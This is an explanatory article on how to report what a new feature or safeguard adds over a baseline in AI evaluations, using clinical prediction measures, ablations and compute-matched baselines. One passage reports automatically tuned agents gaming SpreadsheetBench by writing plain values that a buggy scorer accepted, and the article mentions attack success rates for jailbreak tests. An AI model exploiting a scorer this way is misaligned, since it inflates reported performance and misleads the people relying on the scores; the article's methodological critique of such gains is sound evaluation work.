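# Reporting what a new feature or safety measure adds over a baseline in AI evaluations

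## What an incremental effect is, and the terms needed to report one

An incremental effect is the difference that one addition makes to a system on a stated measure. An evaluator finds it by comparing the system with the addition (the augmented arm) to the same system without it (the baseline arm). In AI evaluation, the addition may be a new input to a classifier, a model update, a tool that an agent can call, or a safeguard that screens a chatbot's answers. Medical researchers have long studied the same kind of effect for blood tests and other markers of disease. In *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013) call it a marker's "incremental value" or "prediction increment". Many of the measures available to AI evaluators come from that field, as do the arguments about which to trust.

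In this invented example, a company runs a classifier over conversations with its chatbot. The classifier gives each conversation a predicted risk, which is a probability that the conversation is harmful. The company divides predicted risk into bands called risk categories, each tied to an action. The system only logs conversations below 2%, sends those from 2% up to 20% to a human reviewer to read, and blocks those at 20% or more. The company's engineers then add a new signal to the classifier and run both versions over the same 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful.

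| Version | Conversations | Logged (below 2%) | Reviewed (2 to 20%) | Blocked (20% or more) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Harmful | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Old | Harmless | 8,900 | 920 | 80 | 9,900 |
| New signal added | Harmful | 15 | 40 | 45 | 100 |
| New signal added | Harmless | 8,800 | 980 | 120 | 9,900 |

With the new signal, the system blocks 45 harmful conversations instead of 30, and lets 15 through with only a log entry instead of 20. It also blocks 40 more harmless conversations. Reviewers have 1,020 cases to read instead of 970, and fewer of them are harmful. A manager who cares mostly about stopping harm sees 50% more harmful conversations blocked. A colleague who counts every wrong decision to block or not to block as one error sees errors rise from 150 to 175. Both have read the table correctly. Whether the new signal helped depends partly on how bad a missed harm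 is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

### Reading the counts

A threshold is the predicted risk at which the action changes, and the example has two. Once an evaluator picks a threshold, every conversation at or above it counts as flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. In medical writing, the TPR is called sensitivity, and one minus the FPR is called specificity. At the 20% threshold, the new signal raises the TPR from 30% to 45% and the FPR from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the 2% threshold, where flagging means either review or blocking, it raises the TPR from 80% to 85% and the FPR from 10.1% to 11.1%.

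Both rates go up at both thresholds, but the company could have raised them without any new signal by lowering the old version's thresholds. A higher TPR is therefore weak evidence of a better classifier unless the evaluator also reports the FPR at the same threshold.

Prevalence is the share of cases that are positive, here 1%. It strongly affects what share of blocked conversations are harmful. The old version blocks 110 conversations, of which 30 (27%) are harmful, and the new version blocks 165, of which 45 (also 27%) are harmful. Nearly three in four blocked conversations are harmless even though the FPR is close to 1%, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations, with the same TPR and FPR, the old version would block 1,500 harmful conversations and about 40 harmless ones, so 97% of its blocks would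 be correct. This calculation assumes that the two rates are the same on both sets. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, warns that such rates often change, because a medical test is likely to catch a larger share of severe cases than of mild ones, so its sensitivity depends on the mix of patients.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart and 1 means perfect separation. The medical literature also calls it the AUC or the c statistic. It depends only on the order of the scores. Cook gives the example of a model that assigns 0.52 to every case of disease and 0.51 to everyone else. The model's AUROC is 1, but its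 probabilities are of little use. With the company's thresholds, such a classifier would block all 10,000 conversations.

For that reason an evaluator also has to check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The category counts allow a rough check. In the old version, 0.2% of the logged conversations, 5.2% of the reviewed ones and 27% of the blocked ones are harmful; in the new version, the figures are 0.2%, 3.9% and 27%. Each falls inside its band, as it should, but a classifier that gave 19% to everything in the review band would also pass. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a model that ranks well but is poorly calibrated: ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On data from 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, yet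 there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

A positive flip is an item that goes from wrong to right when the evaluator makes the addition, and a negative flip is one that goes from right to wrong. The table does not show how many of each there were. The 15 extra harmful conversations that the new version blocks could be 15 positive flips and no negative ones, or 25 positive flips and 10 negative ones. In the second case, the new version lets through 10 harmful conversations that the old one blocked.

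### Better predictions and changed outcomes

All of the measures so far concern prediction. The company can show that the new signal improves the classifier's predictions by comparing the scores from both versions on labelled conversations, without blocking anyone. It can make this comparison using AUROC, calibration, TPR and FPR, as well as the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which subtracts moves between risk categories in the wrong direction from moves in the right direction.

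To show that the new version reduces harm, the company would have to deploy it and observe the results, because a user whose conversation is blocked may give up or may rephrase the request until it passes. For a chatbot safeguard, evaluators commonly measure the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of adversarial requests whose response a judge finds harmful, and over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. When they worry that an AI system helps people do something dangerous, they measure uplift, which is how much people's performance improves when they have access to the system, ideally in a trial that gives only some participants access. The ASR and over-refusal describe how a system behaves under test, so they are closer to measuring real harm than a filter's AUROC is, but they are still indirect measures.

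Net benefit falls between the two tasks. It values the decisions that a set of predictions would trigger by subtracting false positives, weighted by the odds of the action threshold, from true positives. It assumes that someone carries out those decisions and that the decisions work. Van Calster and colleagues argue that, in medicine, statistical measures are essential for evaluating a model, but good discrimination and calibration do not justify claiming that doctors should use it.

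*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects cases showing that predictions do not always improve outcomes. Wisconsin runs an early warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out of school, and an observational study suggested that it had weak or null effects on student success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomized trial of a data-driven advising protocol found that graduation rates rose by seven percentage points. The two results are hard to compare because the students and study designs differ. The Georgia trial also tested the predictions and the advising together, so its result does not show how much the predictions added. In a third case, a large pilot study, researchers randomly gave caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so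 the recommendations had little chance to change outcomes, however good they were.

The labels can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues discuss a healthcare algorithm that looked well calibrated across racial groups when evaluators used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to care. A more direct measure of need revealed large disparities. In the invented example, "harmful" would be a similar proxy if it meant only that a reviewer had ticked a box.

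Past decisions can also hide the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and researchers have found that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate a credit model is among all applicants. Similarly, a company that blocks a conversation does not see how it would have continued. If the company later evaluates a new classifier only on conversations that the old one let through, it measures the new signal on a population the old classifier selected.

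It therefore helps to write down the estimand, the quantity a study is meant to estimate, before choosing a measure. An estimand specifies an outcome, a population and the conditions. "The change in TPR at the 20% threshold among last month's conversations" is one, and "the change in successful frauds per thousand users over six months" is another. Evidence about the first may be a reason to investigate the second, but cannot replace that investigation.

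### The clinical debate and its return in AI evaluation

By the mid-2000s researchers judged new markers for heart disease largely by whether they raised the AUROC. New markers kept failing this test, and even established ones did poorly. In data on 26,901 initially healthy women, Cook found an AUROC of 0.76 for a model with age, blood pressure and smoking, and 0.77 after she added any one of three cholesterol measures. She pointed out that a marker that triples a person's risk may hardly change the AUROC, yet can move one patient's ten-year risk from 8% to 24% and so change the recommended treatment. In response, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues proposed two measures in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (2007; in print 2008): the NRI and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), which is the increase in the gap between the mean predicted risks of positive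 and negative cases. They tested the measures on HDL cholesterol in 3,264 participants of the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Adding HDL cholesterol to the model raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not statistically significant, while the NRI was 0.121 and highly significant.

The net reclassification index (NRI) spread quickly; Kerr and colleagues counted roughly 800 papers that used it and cited the original. Pencina and colleagues had themselves cautioned that it depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of categories. Steyerberg, Vedder and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Incremental Predictive Value of Markers*, reanalysed the same Framingham data with a single cut-off at 20% and got an NRI of 0.058, about half the earlier value. The gain in net benefit at that cut-off was 0.30%. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* raised a more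 serious problem by showing that the index is likely to be positive even when the new marker carries no predictive information. In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, wrote that the NRI had "since been debunked". But Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, kept it among the available measures, provided that researchers fix the categories beforehand and report the results for cases and non-cases separately. In 2025 *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* was still reviewing the controversies.

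Evaluators of AI classifiers are likely to have the same trouble, for much the same reasons. Pencina and colleagues observed that once a model separates cases reasonably well, a new marker needs a very strong association with the outcome to raise the AUROC by a meaningful amount. A mature safety classifier already separates cases that well, so a useful signal may change its AUROC only in the third decimal place. The company's actions also depend on thresholds, and the AUROC contains no information about them. It is therefore very tempting to look for a more responsive measure, and there are many to choose from. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for predictive AI in medicine and warned against 15 of them. Someone who computes many measures and reports the one with the largest gain can make almost any addition look worthwhile, even if every reported number is correct.

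In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, often rest on attack success rates (ASRs) that are not comparable or that do not validly measure what the evaluators have in mind. For example, an ASR might fall from 10% to 4% after a safeguard is added. If the second test used weaker attack prompts, or its judge applied a narrower definition of harm, the six-point difference combines the effect of the safeguard with the effect of the change in the test.

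## Choosing the baseline

An evaluator can avoid mixing two effects by writing down the estimand before running anything. For an incremental effect, that means stating what is being added, which system it is added to, which cases count, and how both arms are configured.

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts a template from international clinical trial guidelines for defining an estimand, the quantity an evaluation aims to estimate. The template has four parts: the population of cases, how the evaluator obtains and handles the data, the metric, and the rule for aggregating the metric over cases. Data handling is easy to leave out. In an earlier evaluation of a system that groups patents by inventor, Binette and colleagues had annotators start from the system's own predictions and correct them. The annotators corrected only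 fairly obvious errors, so the score measured how far the predictions differed from a lightly corrected copy of themselves. Binette and Reiter argue that the evaluation should have stated this as its estimand, not as a caveat. Such labels would also understate the benefit of any new feature, because they keep some of the old system's mistakes, and the new version would be marked wrong where it fixes them.

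Those four parts are enough to define one system's score, but defining a gain also requires a comparator. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the comparator alongside the population, treatment, outcome and any conditioning variables. According to the paper, researchers who don't specify the estimand in advance can switch between several kinds of effect after seeing the data, which makes false positives more likely.

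For the company's classifier, a usable estimand would be "the change in TPR and FPR at the 20% threshold when we add the new signal to the current classifier, with both versions trained on the same data and tuned equally, over all of last month's conversations, with labels from reviewers who see neither version's score". The training condition matters a great deal. Suppose the engineers trained the new version on six more months of data than the old one. They then retrain the old version on the same data, without the signal, and set its threshold so that it blocks 120 harmless conversations, as many as the new version does. If it blocks 41 harmful conversations, the signal accounts for only 4 of the new version's 15 extra blocks, and the other 11 come from the fresh data and the lower threshold. The company would gain 15 blocks by replacing its current classifier with the new version, but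 would lose 4 of them if it shipped the update without the signal. If the signal is expensive or intrusive, the company needs to know how many blocks the signal itself adds.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that an AI agent's score depends on the model, the harness (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps), the environment, the evaluator and the computing budget. Researchers comparing two models should hold the rest constant. If they are comparing two complete products, they should let each keep its own harness, but then they cannot attribute the difference in scores to the model.

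### A gain belongs to a pair of systems

If v(S) is the score of a baseline system S, the gain from adding a component a is v(S + a) − v(S). S appears in both terms, so the gain depends on which baseline is chosen. For medical markers, Kattan proposed in 2003 that a marker be judged by how much it improves a prediction model that is already optimized (quoted in Kerr's 2017 course slides, *Comparing Two Risk Models*).

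The gain from adding a signal can depend heavily on the strength of the baseline. Suppose a signal has an AUROC of 0.70 on its own. Suppose also that the signal and the baseline's score are both normally distributed, with the same spread among positive and negative cases, and are independent within each group. Each AUROC then equals Φ(z) for some value z, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the best combination of the two has z² = z₁² + z₂². Although the signal carries the same information in each case, it raises the AUROC by 0.12 over a baseline of 0.60, by 0.04 over a baseline of 0.80, and by less than 0.02 over a baseline of 0.90.

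The best recent evidence on how baselines affect published gains comes from medicine. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 studies of multimodal prediction models, which combine data sources such as scans, laboratory results and clinical records. An earlier systematic review supplied 81 of the studies, and the other 96 were a probability sample of papers indexed since then in PubMed, a medical database. For each study, Feng compared the main multimodal model with the strongest model that used a single type of data, then weighted the results to represent the full set of papers. The multimodal model performed better in 88.6% of studies. In the 127 studies that reported AUROC for both models, the median gain was 0.042.

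Feng then asked whether each study had fitted a separate model for every data source and tested it on the same cases, which he calls complete benchmarking. A study that combines a CT scan, laboratory values and clinical history would need three single-source models. The mean gain was 0.046 in the 79 studies that did this and 0.080 in the 48 that did not. After adjustment for test-set size, period and external validation, the difference was 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056). The two groups may differ in other ways, and a regression on medians gave a similar difference, but its interval included zero.

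A comparison within studies avoids that problem. In 78 completely benchmarked studies, Feng recalculated the gain as if the researchers had not modelled the strongest single source, and the mean gain rose from 0.046 to 0.108. Removing the strongest comparator can never lower a gain, so only the size of the change was uncertain. If the researchers had modelled only one source, chosen at random, the gain would have risen by 0.035, about the same as the gap between the two groups of studies. The strongest source was often an ordinary one. In 27 of the 60 studies with a model built on structured clinical data, that model was the best single-source model or tied for best.

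The gain also shrank as the comparator got stronger:

| Comparator's AUROC | Median gain | Median share of the room left below 1 that the gain fills | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.70 | 0.127 | 32% | 16 |
| Over 0.70, up to 0.80 | 0.046 | 20% | 45 |
| Over 0.80, up to 0.90 | 0.042 | 28% | 48 |
| Over 0.90 | 0.023 | 38% | 18 |

As a fraction of the gap between the baseline's AUROC and 1, the gain does not decline steadily, so the absolute gain shrinks partly because a score near 1 has little room to rise. Readers therefore need the baseline's AUROC to interpret a gain of 0.04.

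Many of the studies reported little beyond the gain itself. An estimated 42.1% gave an uncertainty estimate for the difference between the models, 22.0% tested both models on data from another site, population or setting, and 21.8% assessed decision utility, for example with net benefit. None evaluated its model prospectively, and only three quantified the cost or burden of obtaining the extra data. Complete benchmarking fell from 69.1% of the older studies to an estimated 46.0% of the recent ones.

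The audit is a preprint by a single author, who did the main coding himself. A second reviewer independently recoded 36 of the studies and agreed with him on complete benchmarking in 33 of the 35 that could be compared. All the models are clinical, so the sizes of the effects it reports may not carry over to safety classifiers or agents. In any field, though, the gain over a baseline can't be calculated if the baseline's result is missing.

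### When additions overlap

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 20% of adversarial requests. Safeguard A alone cuts this to 8%, and so does safeguard B. With both running, the rate is 6%. B therefore removes 12 percentage points from a baseline with no safeguards, but only 2 from a baseline that includes A. Each safeguard alone leaves 40% of the harmful responses, so if the two failed independently, the rate with both would be 3.2%. The higher rate of 6% means they tend to stop the same requests.

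An ablation adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, and it can divide the credit in several ways. Add-one testing adds each part alone to the bare system. Leave-one-out testing removes each part alone from the full system. All-orders averaging adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, then averages what each part added across those orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

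| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum of credits | Configurations to test with n parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 12 | 12 | 24 | n + 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 2 | 4 | n + 1 |
| All orders | 7 | 7 | 14 | 2ⁿ |

The two safeguards together remove 14 points. Only the all-orders credits add up to that total, but calculating them for ten safeguards requires testing 1,024 configurations instead of 11, unless the evaluator uses a random sample of orders. B's all-orders credit of 7 points also doesn't match what any company would gain by installing it. A company with no safeguards gains 12 points, which is the add-one result, and a company that already runs A gains 2, which is the leave-one-out result. All-orders averaging is useful mainly for dividing credit among safeguards.

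Parts can also depend on each other, and then add-one testing errs in the opposite direction. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for evaluating systems of several AI agents, gives an extreme case in which three agents each see one fair coin flip and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows one or two of the flips is right half the time, while someone who knows all three is always right. Add-one testing therefore gives each flip zero credit, and an evaluator who relied on it would discard all three, even though leave-one-out testing gives each a credit of 50 points.

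Many reports add parts to a system one at a time, in a single order, and give the score after each step. In the safeguard example, whichever safeguard is added first is credited with 12 points and the other with 2. Developers who add their own contribution first will make it look six times as useful as the other, even if every reported score is correct. An evaluator with only two or three parts can avoid this problem by publishing the score for every combination.

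### Equal effort in both arms

Developers often put more effort into the system with the addition than into the baseline. They may write better prompts for it, connect more tools, let it compute for longer, tune it for weeks or give it several attempts. Any of these could also have helped the baseline. Extra attempts alone can produce a large gap. If a system has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 83% of tasks at least once in five attempts.

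Multi-agent systems show the problem clearly because they make more model calls than a single agent does. Researchers have often compared them with a single greedy pass, in which one model answers once and picks the most probable next word at each step. In a single-author preprint, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a greedy pass and results were also available for a baseline that drew several samples from one model. Against that sampled baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared or turned into losses.

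In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), five agents answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. Across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single run and 71.5% for the debate, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate averaged 74.7%. Collecting five answers raised accuracy, and the discussion that followed then lowered it by about three points on average.

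This comparison is convincing even though the two arms used unequal resources, because the vote is the first stage of the debate, so it used less and still did better. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's general rule, a baseline rules out a gain from coordination if it uses no more resources than the augmented arm and scores at least as well. To credit a gain, the augmented arm must beat a baseline that uses at least as much of every resource the evaluator declared in advance. The resources he lists are reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while it works towards an answer), total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Even then, the evaluator has shown a gain only over that baseline, and a better single-agent method may exist.

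Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of thinking tokens equal and found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked steps. They expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. They also found that the budget controls in some commercial interfaces, particularly Gemini 2.5's, can inflate the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems. Counting the tokens each arm used is therefore safer than relying on the budget setting. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes one such count, the total output tokens per episode across all the agents in a system.

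Unequal tuning can exaggerate a feature's benefit, just as unequal compute can. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents improved by automated search scored 0.112 above the stock agent, while a single agent improved by the same kind of search scored 0.097 above it. The remaining difference of 0.015 is well within noise (p = 0.80). The team structure may still have a small benefit, but nearly all of the original gain came from the search. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team only tied with the single agent, at 0.739.

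*AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports an even larger correction from a different field, in which AI agents try to speed up the software that runs language models. The best kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, appeared to run 10.6 times as fast as its baseline, but it ran only 2.03 times as fast as what the paper calls an honest baseline. The kernel was still a real improvement, but most of the apparent speedup came from comparing it with a slow baseline.

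Giving both arms equal effort can mean giving them different prompts, since a prompt written for the augmented arm may suit the baseline badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network set up by nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators always score both arms' outputs with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also hold prompts and settings constant depends on the question. If they want to know what each system can do, they should look for the settings that bring out its best performance. When comparing two arms, a fair way to do that is to give each the same number of tuning trials and use the best prompt found for each.

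Tuning trials need their own data. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts for the augmented arm, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be 3.7 points above the prompts' true level. If the baseline had only one prompt, the augmented arm will appear 3.7 points better on average by chance alone. NAAIMES recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another set unseen during tuning. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, which lets readers check whether both arms received the same amount of tuning.

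Agents sometimes learn to exploit a quirk of the test during tuning. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a quirk in SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks. The released scoring program read cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. An agent that learned to write plain values instead of formulas would score far better without being any better at spreadsheets. Automatically tuned agents gained 29 to 38 percentage points on this benchmark in the paper's own runs. To audit such gains, the researchers repaired the scoring and also added the learned rule, with no other changes, to the untuned baseline. The second check is easy to run for any evaluator who can state the learned rule in a sentence.

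People's time is a resource too. At the 2% threshold, the company's new classifier flags 1,185 conversations for review or blocking, 105 more than the old one. To compare the two equally, the company should lower the old classifier's threshold until it also flags 1,185 conversations, then count the harmful ones it still misses.

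## Measuring a gain in discrimination

Matching the two versions on how many conversations they flag gives a fair comparison at one threshold. To compare them at every threshold, evaluators usually report the change in AUROC. AUROC measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It can be calculated in two ways that give the same answer.

### Counting pairs or measuring an area

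The company's test set has 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless conversations, which makes 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful conversation has the higher predicted risk, as ½ if the two are tied, and as 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average over all the pairs. With only the three risk categories to go on, the counts are:

| Version | Harmful one in the higher category | Tied | Harmful one in the lower category | AUROC |
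|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 739,600 | 226,400 | 24,000 | 0.861 |
| New | 792,100 | 176,600 | 21,300 | 0.889 |

The new signal therefore raises the AUROC by 0.028.

The other method uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Both versions' curves run from (0, 0), where nothing is flagged, to (1, 1), where everything is. The category table gives two points in between for each version. The old version's are an FPR of 0.8% with a TPR of 30%, and an FPR of 10.1% with a TPR of 80%. Joining the points with straight lines makes three strips under each curve, and each strip's area is its width times its average height. The old version's strips add up to 0.001 + 0.051 + 0.809 = 0.861, and the new version's to 0.003 + 0.064 + 0.822 = 0.889.

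Drawing straight lines has the same effect as counting each tie as half. Ties make up 23% of the old version's pairs and 18% of the new version's, so the categories discard a lot of information. If each version also ranks conversations better than chance within a category, both AUROCs are higher than the straight lines give, and the gain could be larger or smaller than 0.028. The company should use the raw scores, which it has, but someone with only the published table has to use the straight lines.

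### The part of the curve in use

Most of the area under the curve lies at false positive rates where the company never operates. The area to the right of the 2% threshold accounts for 0.809 of the old version's 0.861. A service with a million conversations a day and the same 1% prevalence has 990,000 harmless ones. It would flag 9,900 of them a day at an FPR of 1%, and 99,000 at 10%. If flagging means blocking, only the far left of the curve is useful.

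An evaluator can therefore choose an FPR that the deployment can tolerate and report the TPR at that rate. At an FPR of 1%, the straight lines give a TPR of about 31% for the old version and 37% for the new one, so the new version catches six more of the 100 harmful conversations for the same 99 false alarms. At the 20% threshold, the new version made 15 extra blocks, with an FPR of 1.2%. The old version's TPR at that FPR would be about 32%, so the company could have gained two of those 15 blocks just by lowering the old version's threshold.

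Up to an FPR of 0.8%, the categories are too coarse to show a difference between the two versions. Both block three harmful conversations for every eight harmless ones in that range, so their lines coincide. The raw scores might show a gain or a loss there.

The TPR at a fixed FPR also depends on few cases. The 99 highest-scoring harmless conversations set the threshold, and each harmful conversation is worth a whole percentage point. Partial AUROC uses more of the data by taking the area over a range of FPRs from 0 to some limit f:

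pAUROC(f) = ∫₀ᶠ TPR(u) du

The area under the ROC curve for FPRs from 0 to f is at most f, so dividing it by f gives the average TPR over that range. For FPRs up to 10%, this average is 51.5% for the old version and 57.9% for the new one. Some software rescales the result again so that chance performance scores 0.5, so a report should give the formula. The evaluator should also fix f in advance, because otherwise they could pick the range with the largest gain.

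In the example, FPRs up to 10% contribute only 0.006 of the 0.028 gain in AUROC. A reader who sees only the 0.028 can't tell that most of it comes from thresholds too low for the company to use, or that the TPR at an FPR of 1% rises by six points. Kerr reports both kinds of figure for a medical marker that raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.920 and the TPR at a fixed FPR from 0.672 to 0.758.

### What a signal adds to the existing score

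Engineers often support a new signal by giving its own AUROC. This shows that the signal is related to the outcome, but the existing classifier may already contain the same information. To find out what the signal adds, an evaluator can run a nested test, in which one model contains everything in the other plus the signal:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the baseline score alone. This is often a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.
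2. Fit the same kind of model on the same cases, with the baseline score and the signal as inputs.
3. Calculate both AUROCs on cases that neither model saw during fitting, and subtract.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, applied this test to language model updates. They wanted to predict negative flips, which are items the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. They studied open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Their main results cover five updates within a model family. They report a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model is so much stronger than the old one.

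The baseline was the new model's confidence in its answer, measured as the probability of its preferred option for multiple-choice questions and the average log-probability per token for longer answers. Using only items that the old model had answered correctly, the researchers fitted one logistic regression with confidence alone and another with confidence plus one signal. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the items into five parts and tests the models on each part after fitting them on the other four.

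One of their signals, the logit margin, measures how far the new model's preferred option is ahead of the runner-up. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, its AUROC alone was between 0.80 and 0.85, almost as high as that of confidence. Adding it to confidence changed the AUROC by between −0.010 and +0.001, because the margin and confidence measure nearly the same thing. Another signal, likelihood drift, compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same text. On the MATH benchmark, in the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, its AUROC alone was only 0.56, but adding it to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.055. Choosing between the margin and drift by their separate AUROCs would therefore have favored the margin, which added almost nothing to confidence.

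The table gives one signal for each benchmark. For the multiple-choice benchmarks it is the old model's logit margin, and for the others it is likelihood drift measured on the new model's answer.

| Benchmark | Negative flips per update | AUROC of confidence alone | Change when the signal is added | Updates with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 217 to 365 | 0.82 to 0.85 | −0.048 to +0.023 | 1 of 5 |
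| GPQA (multiple choice) | 38 to 61 | 0.65 to 0.74 | +0.007 to +0.050 | 5 of 5 |
| GSM8K (easier mathematics) | 31 to 132 | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 2 of 5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 115 to 248 | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 4 of 5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 to 17 | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 17 to 40 | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

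Sheng and Lu conclude that confidence is the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while signals that compare the two models help more often on harder mathematics and code. The evidence is strongest for MATH, where every update has more than 100 flips and three show gains of 0.055 to 0.079. GPQA fits the conclusion less well, since the old model's margin helped a little in all five updates, but accuracy on GPQA is close to chance and each update has few flips.

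The HumanEval results are very uncertain because each update has only 10 to 17 flips, which leaves two to four in each of the five test parts. The largest gain among the five updates within a model family came from this benchmark. In the Gemma update, adding a signal related to likelihood drift raised the AUROC by 0.337 over confidence alone. However, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.61 when Sheng and Lu used it directly, without fitting a regression. Most likely, some of the regressions learned the wrong direction from so few flips. Measured against 0.61, the gain would be less than half as large.

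Sheng and Lu excluded another signal from the main comparison because it overlaps too much with the outcome. The signal is the difference between the two models' probabilities for the answer options. On items that the old model got right, any change of answer is a negative flip, so this signal largely measures whether the flip happened. It raised the AUROC on MMLU-Pro by 0.126 to 0.177. An unusually large gain is a good reason to check whether a signal overlaps with the outcome in this way.

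Restricting the test to those items also requires knowing the correct answers, which a company often doesn't in deployment. When Sheng and Lu included all the items, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. On MBPP, in the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, choosing those requests by likelihood drift repaired 8 of 26 flips, while choosing them by confidence repaired 4. Using likelihood drift left overall accuracy unchanged, because the old model got as many other items wrong that the new model had got right.

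A larger study gives a much firmer negative result. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, help to detect the classifier's mistakes. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and added this to a baseline of two confidence measures. They fitted both versions on data from one hospital and tested them on data from that hospital and two external sources, using two classifiers. For the findings that the classifiers had flagged, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.023 to +0.005. The negative result is informative because the confidence intervals excluded any gain above 0.011.

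The worst change was on the Vietnamese data, where the maps alone had an AUROC of 0.618 for one classifier. At the original hospital, after accounting for confidence, errors had been slightly more common when that classifier's maps were concentrated on the chest. In Vietnam this relationship was reversed, so the weight learned at the first hospital moved the scores in the wrong direction. Refitting the weights on local data removed the harm but gave no clear gain (0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024). A company that fits a signal's weight on one population and deploys it in another should run the nested test on data from the second population.

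### One hypothesis, one test

Medical researchers have often tested a new marker twice. They first test whether its regression coefficient differs from zero, and if it does, they test whether adding the marker increases the AUROC. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, prove that the two tests have the same null hypothesis.

Let risk(X) be the true probability of the outcome given the baseline predictors X, and risk(X, Y) the true probability given both X and the new signal Y. If the signal adds no information, the two are equal for every case, and so are their AUROCs. The proof of the converse, that equal AUROCs mean the signal adds no information, starts from a standard result in decision theory. Of all the rules that use X and Y, flagging the cases with the highest risk(X, Y) gives the highest possible TPR at each FPR. Ranking by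 risk(X) is one of those rules, so its ROC curve can never be above the curve for risk(X, Y). If the areas are equal, the curves must therefore coincide. The two sets of risks then have the same distribution, and so the same variance. But the variance of risk(X, Y) exceeds that of risk(X) by exactly the average of [risk(X, Y) − risk(X)]². Since the variances are equal, that average is zero, and the two risks are the same for every case.

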